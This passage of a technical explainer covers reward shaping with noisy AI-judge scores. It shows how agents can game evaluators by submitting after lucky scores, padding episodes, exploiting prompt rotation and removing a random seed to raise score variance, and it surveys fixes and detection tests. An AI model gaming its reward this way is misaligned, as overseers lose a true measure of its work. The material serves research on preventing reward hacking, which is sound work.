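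Agents that never repaid the bonus took longer routes to collect more of it. Settlement worked only with the average subtracted, and even then the agents took 51 steps, despite the guarantee about optimal policies. A ten-step delay did well with or without subtracting the average. Each row appears to come from a single training run with 16 parallel copies of the environment, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

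### Correcting rewards from value estimates

Repayment also cancels harmless shaping rewards. For example, adding a shaping reward equal to the task reward would leave the best policy unchanged, but repayment would still cancel it. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADOPS, a method that instead corrects a shaping reward only when it would change whether an action looks better or worse than the current policy.

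It uses separate critics for the task reward (E) and the shaping reward (I). For each action, the program computes

Ω = V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s') − F.

If the action is worse than the policy's average on the task reward alone (Q_E < V_E), the program adds min(0, Ω − ε) to the shaping reward, where ε is a tiny positive constant here. This keeps the action worse than average overall. Otherwise, the program adds max(0, Ω), which keeps the action at least as good as average.

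Suppose an agent holds a lucky score. It submits three times in four, for a task return of 0.58, and otherwise revises, for a task return of 0.66, so its average task return, V_E, is 0.60. Revising would lose the lucky score and bring a shaping reward of −0.17. With no discounting and no further shaping reward expected, revising is worth 0.66 − 0.17 = 0.49 in total, less than the 0.58 from submitting. ADOPS adds 0.60 − 0.66 + 0.17 = 0.11 to the reward for revising, which raises its total value to 0.60 and makes it the better choice again.

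The correction depends on accurate critics. If the task critic valued the revision at 0.59 instead of 0.66, the revision would count as worse than average and get no correction, and the agent would keep submitting. The proof assumes exact values and a training algorithm that never settles on a policy when changing one action would be strictly preferable. For estimated values, it assumes the error stays bounded. Unlike settlement, ADOPS doesn't require episodes to end or shaping rewards to be independent of later actions.

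Forbes and colleagues tested these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game where rewards are so rare that agents need an exploration bonus to find them. Their bonus, random network distillation, is larger for screens that a neural network predicts poorly. With settlement, the agent soon learned to stand still and never scored. Episodes can last 4,500 steps, and over that many steps at γ = 0.99, settlement multiplies the earliest bonuses by more than 10^19 before deducting them. The test had only one run with the average subtracted and one without, but the size of the deduction is enough to explain the failure.

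In preliminary runs of reward matching, shorter delays worked better, unlike in DoorKey. Even the best delay, one step, did significantly worse than the plain bonus. All versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than the plain bonus over 20 runs each, but only one version's improvement was significant (p = 0.038). That version phases in the corrections during training because the critics' early estimates are poor. A bonus for unfamiliar screens is very different from a judge's progress score, so these results are little evidence of how well ADOPS would stop an agent from keeping lucky scores.

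### Storing and averaging draws

The easiest change to the scoring is to draw a state's score once and use it in both the reward for entering the state and the reward for leaving it. The noise in the scores between the first and last states then cancels. The program still needs to cancel the final potential, and it should discard each score after that visit so that the agent can't learn the score's error over later episodes.

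Averaging k independent draws divides the standard deviation of the random error by √k. In the search with normal errors of σ = 0.05 and a penalty of 0.01 per edit, an agent with a correctly scored report gained 0.025. Averaging four draws reduces σ to 0.025 and that gain to almost nothing. The agent still edits after scores that are too low, so the reports it submits are still overrated by about 0.02 on average.

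How much averaging helps depends on how much of the error is random. When Yagubyan's two judges scored single responses instead of comparing them, 44.7% of the variance came from repeated scoring of the same question. Averaging four draws would lower that share to about 17%. The remaining variance includes predictable error that differs between questions, as well as real differences in quality.

For some judges, predictable error is the larger problem. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares repeated scores from one judge with scores from three different judges. Over ten runs, one judge's scores for the same output had an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the criterion. Between judges, it was 0.100 to 0.221. Averaging one judge's draws would barely reduce that disagreement.

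*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) shows the same limit for majority votes. If the errors of k votes have correlation ρ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Votes from the same Qwen3 judge had correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 on one benchmark, so ten of them are worth barely more than one. A stronger judge reduces some biases. The measured bias towards padded answers fell from 0.547 for the smallest model to about 0.13 for the strongest, but that model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

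Using different judges helps more, though less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and on 5.1% of items all nine were wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5. If errors in progress scores overlap to the same degree, averaging would cut the standard deviation of the error by about a third for the first panel and about half for the second. Both studies measured wrong verdicts, so the figures may not carry over exactly to progress scores.

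### Rotating prompts while caching scores

*A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) combines prompt rotation with score caching in AgentTune. The cache key doesn't include the prompt, so each text keeps the score from the first prompt used on it, even after the prompt rotates.

This hardly matters for long reports, because nearly every version is new and gets its own prompt, so errors specific to one prompt average out over similar reports. The two defences do conflict when short answers recur, because the agent can learn which answers happened to get a prompt that scores them too high.

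Rotation also turns some predictable error into random error, which an agent can keep by choosing when to submit. Suppose half of the prompts overrate a neat summary by 0.06 and the other half score it correctly. An agent that sees its score can make trivial edits until it gets a prompt that overrates the summary, then submit and keep the 0.06. If it starts with a prompt that scores correctly, this takes two edits on average and incurs a penalty of 0.02.

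It is better to pick one prompt for each episode and add the episode to the cache key. Trivial edits then don't change the prompt, and the next episode can use a different one. In GRPO, all runs in a group should share a prompt so that prompt differences don't add noise to the comparison. Errors common to all the prompts remain, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that differences in prompt style did not account for the errors that judges share.

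AgentTune can also cap a judge's score at 0.2 if an answer shares no words with the retrieved text. This check limits one kind of predictable error without another model call, but an agent can learn to avoid the cap by including a few words from the text.

### A critic that subtracts the draw

At a training time limit, keeping the last potential and bootstrapping left a random error of γε_T in the target. The program can remove it by giving the critic the draw. The network estimates only the task value V(s), and the program computes the shaped value as V(s) − d, where d is the shared draw for that state. The target at the cut-off becomes

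r + γd_T − d + γ(V(s_T) − d_T) = r + γV(s_T) − d.

If the critic subtracts the last draw, that draw cancels completely, including its random error. In the earlier cut-off example, r = 0, V(s_T) = 0.80 and the previous score is 0.50. If the evaluator scores the last draft 0.68 instead of its true 0.60, an ordinary critic that has learned the predictable error of 0.03 gives a target of 0.342. The critic that subtracts the draw gives 0.292, the same as with a correct score.

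It also removes the agent's reason to wait for the time limit. The agent with a lucky score of 0.845 could submit for 0.60 or wait and get about 0.84. With this critic, waiting is worth 0.99 × 0.60, or 0.594, so the agent submits.

The drawback is that shaping now cancels on every step where the learner uses this critic:

r + γd' − d + γ(V(s') − d') − (V(s) − d) = r + γV(s') − V(s).

This is the prediction error without shaping. If the estimates of V start at zero, a learner that relies on these errors gets no guidance from the evaluator. To keep the guidance, the program can use an ordinary critic and correct only for the random error in the score at the cut-off. It needs a prediction m(s) of the average score for each state, perhaps from a small network trained on past draws. It then bootstraps from V'(s_T) − (d_T − m(s_T)), which removes the random error to the extent that m is accurate.

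The critic must subtract the same draw that entered the reward. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, tested a related correction that adds a learned potential back to the shaped value before the agent chooses an action. It used the latest version of the potential, while earlier rewards had used older ones. Agents still found the best policy when the advice was bad, but good advice made them learn more slowly.

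### Hiding the score or fixing the end

Hiding the score keeps the agent from timing its submission to a lucky draw. The designer has to remove the score from the prompt, along with any comments that reveal it, and block access to the evaluator, but the agent then loses feedback that could help it revise. A compromise is to show the agent one draw and use a separate draw for the reward. This adds an evaluator call for each state, but the agent learns nothing about the random error in its return. It doesn't work with a deterministic evaluator, because both calls give the same score.

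The designer can also fix the number of steps, as Müller and Kudenko did, so that the agent can't choose when to stop. This wastes steps on easy tasks and cuts off hard ones. If the program stores each text's score, the agent can still keep a draft that got a lucky score until the end.

Scoring the final version again after the agent submits works better. The program subtracts the old score and adds the new one, whose random error the agent could not have known when it submitted. This takes one extra evaluator call per episode and suits designers who want to keep the last potential so that failed runs still differ in reward. But an ending that the evaluator consistently overrates still earns too much, whether the designer hides the score, fixes the number of steps or scores the final version again.

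### Fading the shaping out

Behboudian and colleagues propose policy-invariant explicit shaping, which keeps the advice separate from the task reward. The agent learns one value function from the task reward and another from the advice. It chooses actions by the sum of the two, with a weight on the advice value that starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. After that, the agent chooses actions using only the values learned from the task reward.

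The method found the best policy on a four-cell grid even when the advice pointed away from the goal. With good advice, it sped up learning on a larger grid and a pole-balancing task. The best C on the small grid was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, so the designer has to guess how good the evaluator is before training.

On Montezuma's Revenge, Forbes and colleagues applied the fading weight to the exploration reward itself. The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped sharply as the weight approached zero halfway through training and never recovered. The difference between their final scores and those of agents trained with the plain bonus was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

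If the weight multiplies a noisy shaping reward, the agent can also gain from keeping lucky scores during most of the fade. With errors of up to 0.3 and a penalty of 0.01 per edit, trivial edits to a correctly scored report are worth the penalty until the weight falls to about 0.13. The agent then has to unlearn the habit, which may take a long time if it has stopped trying other actions.

### The fixes compared

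Each row below describes one fix added to ordinary shaping that keeps the last potential. "Final predictable error" is the evaluator's recurring error on the last state, and "interior noise" is the random error from earlier states that remains in the full return.

| Fix | Random error kept by stopping | Final predictable error | Interior noise | Truncation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-terminal rule | Removed; only on average with fresh draws | Removed if both calls share it | Remains with fresh draws | Correct only if the limit belongs to the task | Large charge or bonus on the last step |
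| Settlement | Removed | Removed | Removed | Settle or subtract the balance in the critic, not both | Late charge that grows with episode length |
| Reward matching | Removed | Removed | Removed | Same as settlement, for payments not yet taken back | The best delay depends on the task |
| ADOPS | Corrected if the critics are accurate | Corrected if the critics are accurate | Reduced only where it would change the choice | Needs no settlement at the limit | Two accurate critics |
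| One stored draw per visit | Remains | Remains | Removed | Random error remains | Needs another fix for the last score |
| Average of k draws | Divided by about √k | Remains | Divided by √k | Random error divided by √k | k times as many calls |
| Several judges | Reduced | Partly reduced | Reduced | Random error reduced | More calls, and judges share errors |
| Prompt rotation on each call | May increase | Prompt-specific part averages out | May increase with fresh draws | Random error may increase | Noisier scores |
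| Critic that subtracts the draw | Remains on submission | Remains on submission | Unchanged | Random error removed at training limits | Can cancel the evaluator's guidance |
| Hidden scores | Averages zero | Remains | Unchanged | Random error averages zero | Less feedback for the agent |
| New score after submission | Averages zero | Remains | Unchanged | Needs a new score at the limit too | One more call per episode |
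| Fading out | Falls to zero | Falls to zero | Falls to zero | Falls to zero | Guidance ends, and the right speed is hard to guess |

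## How to test whether an agent keeps lucky scores

After choosing a fix, a designer still needs to check that the program applies it and that the agent no longer gains from lucky scores. When evaluating dynamic reward shaping, Bahrpeyma recommends testing for terminal-state leakage, which is shaping reward that stays in the return because of how an episode ends. The same review lists automated checks of terminal states as an open problem.

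### An accounting check

The simplest test needs only the training logs. For each episode, add up the discounted shaping rewards and then add the score of the starting state, d_0:

residual = d_0 + Σ γ^t F_t, summing over t = 0, …, T − 1,

where F_t is the shaping reward actually paid on the step from s_t. With shared draws and the zero-terminal rule, the residual is zero in every episode, apart from rounding. This follows from the finite sum derived earlier, which *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) also gives.

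In the report-writing example, the starting draft scored 0.50 and the revision received a reward of 0.173. If the program gives no reward on submission, the residual is 0.673, the discounted score of the revision. If it subtracts that discounted score on submission, the residual is zero.

With shared draws, the size of the residual often identifies the bug:

| What the program does | Residual |
|---|---|
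| Sets the last potential to zero | 0 |
| Keeps the last potential | γ^T d_T |
| Pays no shaping reward on the last step | γ^(T−1) d_(T−1) |
| Starts by subtracting the previous episode's last score | d_0 minus that score |
| Uses the next episode's starting state as the last state | γ^T times that state's score |

Residuals should be reported separately for terminated and truncated episodes because the correct value can differ. If a time limit exists only for training and the learner bootstraps there, the program should keep the last potential, which should leave a residual of γ^T d_T. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* requires a zero potential at time limits too, which is right for a learner that doesn't bootstrap there. A program that swaps the termination and truncation flags could have the same average residual over all episodes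 as a correct one.

With fresh draws, the residual is noisy even when the code is correct, but its average should still be zero. If the evaluator scores new drafts 0.02 higher than old ones, the average rises to 0.98 in undiscounted episodes of 50 steps, because the bias enters at each of the 49 intermediate states. The check for settlement is instead that the shaping rewards should add up to zero without d_0.

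The check should use the learner's own discount factor, or it will miss a program that computes shaping rewards with γ = 0.99 and then adds them up without discounting. It should also cover the rewards after any rescaling, because terms that cancel in the raw rewards may no longer cancel if the scale changes during an episode.

### Scoring the final state again

A residual of γ^T d_T shows that the agent could keep a lucky score, but not that it does. To find out, take the final state of each episode, score it again k times with the same evaluator and settings, and subtract the average from the score used in training:

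gap = d_T − (average of the k new scores).

The true potential and the predictable error appear in both terms of the gap, so they cancel. If the agent's choices didn't depend on the random error, the gap averages zero. A positive average means episodes tended to end on lucky scores.

Chen and colleagues already score unchanged outputs repeatedly to measure judge noise. The re-scoring test needs only these repeated scores and the score that the learner received.

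The number of episodes required depends on the noise. Without selection, a single gap has variance σ²(1 + 1/k). To detect an average gap of Δ with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the sample size is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ²(1 + 1/k) / Δ².

With σ = 0.2, k = 4 and Δ = 0.05, this is 7.85 × 0.05 / 0.0025, or about 157 episodes. Other cases are:

| Noise σ | Average gap | Episodes, k = 1 | Episodes, k = 4 | Episodes, k = 16 |
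|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 252 | 157 | 134 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 1,570 | 982 | 834 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 99 | 62 | 53 |

Scoring each state once more uses the fewest evaluator calls if episodes are plentiful. In the top row it takes 252 calls, whereas four new scores for each of 157 episodes take 628. More scores per state help when episodes are scarce.

The average gap can show an effect that a single gap is too noisy to reveal. With σ = 0.2 and k = 4, one gap has a standard deviation of 0.22, more than four times the effect in the example. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) reports the same limit for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small set of questions. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain. The typical error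 of a single estimate fell from 15.5 to 5.7 percentage points but was still as large as a typical gain.

The test can give a false alarm if the evaluator has changed since training. Re-scoring the drafts the agent went on to revise guards against this. In the earlier search for lucky scores, the accepted draft's error averages 0.245. The rejected drafts, about 4.5 per episode, have an average error of about −0.055, so the errors over all drafts average zero. Banking therefore produces positive gaps on final drafts and negative gaps on earlier ones, whereas a change in the evaluator would usually shift both in the same direction.

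The episodes to re-score should be a random sample, including runs that reached the time limit. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), on rankings of language models, points out that sorting by a noisy score selects favourable noise even when every model is evaluated only once. For the same reason, re-scoring only the best runs would produce a positive gap even for an agent that never saw a score.

The new scores must also bypass any cache, or every gap will be zero. A deterministic evaluator also gives a gap of zero, even if the agent tried small edits until one scored well. To detect such a search, the tester can score several versions of the final text with equally trivial changes. If the evaluator draws a fresh score each time, the tester should check the score the agent could see before deciding whether to end the episode. If that was the score for leaving the state, the arrival score may show no gap.

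### Comparing with people or the task's outcome

Re-scoring misses predictable errors because the evaluator repeats them. If an agent has learned to open every report with a summary that the evaluator overrates, the new scores will be too high by the same amount. *SOTA or Luck?* notes that removing selection bias from a benchmark score doesn't show that the score measures the right thing.

An independent measure h of the same final state separates the two errors. Let m be the average of the new scores. Then

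d_T − h = (d_T − m) + (m − h).

The revision in the running example scored 0.68 in training. If the new scores average 0.63 and careful human readers give it 0.60, the random error was 0.05 and the predictable error was 0.03.

The warning sign is a difference between m and h that grows during training, or that is larger for the trained agent's endings than for the starting policy's. A constant difference may only mean that the evaluator scores everything too high. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a language model revised essays using an evaluator's feedback. The evaluator's scores rose while human scores fell, although nobody updated the model's weights.

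If a program can check the task's outcome, that outcome is usually the best thing to compare the reward with. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* tested using the progress score directly as the reward instead of turning it into potential differences. The episode reward kept rising while the success rate rose at first and then fell, so the reward curve alone would not have shown the decline.

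Another language model is a weaker check because judges share errors. The tester also can't simply subtract an assumed bias, because the judge may not have it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examined fifteen judges and found a strong preference for long answers among cheap models but none among the most capable ones.

Human review is too slow to repeat after every change, so it makes sense to have people or a slower evaluator label a sample of finished runs. Hegazy and colleagues calibrate their stopping rule on such a sample. In their protein-design experiments, a fast structure predictor scores each proposal and a slower one supplies the labels. They treat runs as independent, but not the rounds within a run, which is sensible for these tests too.

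### Does a lucky score make the agent stop?

The gap shows that endings and lucky scores are correlated. A more direct test holds the report fixed and changes only the score. The tester saves the agent's state just before a decision, restarts it many times with different scores from the evaluator's normal range, and counts how often it submits. If the agent submits 30% of the time with a score of 0.55 and 40% of the time with 0.65, about 350 restarts with each score will detect the difference with 80% power. Each restart needs only one decision, so the test takes little compute.

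Using existing logs is harder, because a good report tends to score well and also gives the agent a reason to stop. Controlling for the average of four new scores doesn't fully solve this, since that average is also noisy. The training score still carries some extra information about the report's quality, so it will seem to affect stopping even if the agent never saw it.

A shuffling test avoids the problem. For each draft, the training score and the four new scores are five draws from the same distribution. If the agent didn't react to random error, any of the five would be equally likely to have been the training score. The tester can choose one of the five at random for each draft, measure how strongly the chosen scores predict stopping, and repeat this many times. If the agent doesn't react to random error, the real training scores should predict stopping no better than the randomly chosen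 ones.

A positive result still doesn't prove banking, because an agent that can't judge its own work well has good reason to treat a high score as evidence that the report is finished. It would do so even under the zero-terminal rule, where a lucky score adds no reward. The useful comparison is therefore between agents trained with and without the final potential.

### Making the agent continue

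Another test is needed to show what the agent gave up by stopping. The program can refuse a random sample of submissions and make the episode continue, without using those runs for training. If the agent stopped because of a lucky score, the next score will tend to be lower even if the quality stays the same. In the search example, the average score would fall from 0.845 to 0.60 after another trivial edit.

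The report's quality can also change when the agent is forced to continue, so the tester needs an independent measure of quality before and after. An agent that has learned to make only trivial edits may add nothing during the extra steps, even if useful work remains. Giving the saved report to an agent trained without shaping would show more of what was left undone.

*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* studies other agents but offers a partial model for this test. It collects runs in which the agent has to repair its plan in every round, then uses up to 300 labelled before-and-after pairs to estimate how often repair fixes a wrong plan or spoils a correct one. In the worst case it measured, repair spoiled about 94% of correct plans. If quality falls after a submission is refused, the agent may therefore have been right to stop.

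*Done, But Still Working* (2026) scores the intermediate versions of code written by agents to find out how often a stopping rule would apply, how often the code changes afterwards, and whether the changes make it more correct. You can measure the first two from ordinary logs, but the third needs labels. The saved versions must also be complete. In the paper, leaving out some pending changes made code that had changed look unchanged, which altered the conclusions about when to stop.

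### What researchers have measured so far

As of early December 2026, searches of the preprint server arXiv find no experiment that trains agents on noisy shaping rewards, compares keeping the final potential with setting it to zero, and tests whether the agents stop when they get a lucky score. These searches would miss work published only elsewhere.

Published experiments cover parts of the problem. Cipollone and colleagues compared keeping the final potential with setting it to zero, but their potentials had no random error. Müller and Kudenko used a learned potential in fixed-length episodes. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* tested removing the progress reward, the subtask plan or the potential-based form, but did not vary the terminal rule.

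The best measurements of selected luck come from Hu and Tang's loops, where the noise comes from using few questions, not from a judge. With 16 questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points; with 256, it did so by 1 to 5 points. They also tested GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, with 16 questions. It reported a gain of 18.8 points on one task when the real gain was 1.2. A fixed rule keeps the higher score in these systems, so the results show how large the bias can be but not whether an agent would learn to seek it.

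*EdgeBench* (2026) describes an agent that removed a fixed random seed in a task based on the dungeon game NetHack, after recognising that more variable results gave it a better chance of a high score. Across 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484. The noise came from the game, and the reward involved no potentials.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A small simulated version of the report task would be enough for a first experiment. The simulator stores each report's true quality and adds random error to produce the score, so the tester can measure luck exactly. The predictions are precise if the experiment uses the errors and edit penalty from the earlier search problem, without discounting. The time limit should be long enough that it almost never matters.

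Half of the episodes start with a finished report, correctly scored at 0.60, and the best action is to submit it immediately. In the other half, the agent can also choose a final revision that raises quality by 0.08, carries a penalty of 0.02 and ends the episode. The experiment varies the final potential, how scores are drawn and whether the agent sees the current score. With fresh draws, the visible score is the one the program will subtract if the agent leaves the state.

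An agent that learned the best policy for its rewards would behave as follows:

| Final potential | Draws | Score | Average lucky error when submitting a finished report | Trivial edits to a finished report | Makes the useful revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Shared | Visible | 0.245 | 5.5 | No |
| Kept | Shared | Hidden | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Kept | Fresh | Visible | 0.245 | 5.5 | No |
| Kept | Fresh | Hidden | 0 | 0 | Yes |
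| Zero | Shared | Visible | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Zero | Shared | Hidden | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Zero | Fresh | Visible | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Zero | Fresh | Hidden | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Real agents would fall short of these figures, especially with fresh draws, where noise slows learning. The important comparison is between how much showing the score changes behaviour when the potential is kept and how much it does when the potential is zero. This largely removes the effects of a kept potential counting quality twice and of a visible score giving the agent information about its work.

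Two additions would test more of the theory. With fresh draws and a kept potential, showing the agent only the arrival score should produce no banking. And if the evaluator overrates one kind of ending by 0.03, that ending should become more common under a kept potential, even when scores are hidden, but not under a zero potential.

Each of the eight conditions needs several independent training runs, because episodes from one run all reflect the same learned policy. Using too few runs can mislead. In three exploratory runs on one task, Hu and Tang's loops appeared to make the model worse, but the loss did not recur in eight new runs with hypotheses fixed in advance. If the simulated agents do keep lucky scores, the next step is to replace the simulated evaluator with a language-model judge, on a task whose outcome a program can check.
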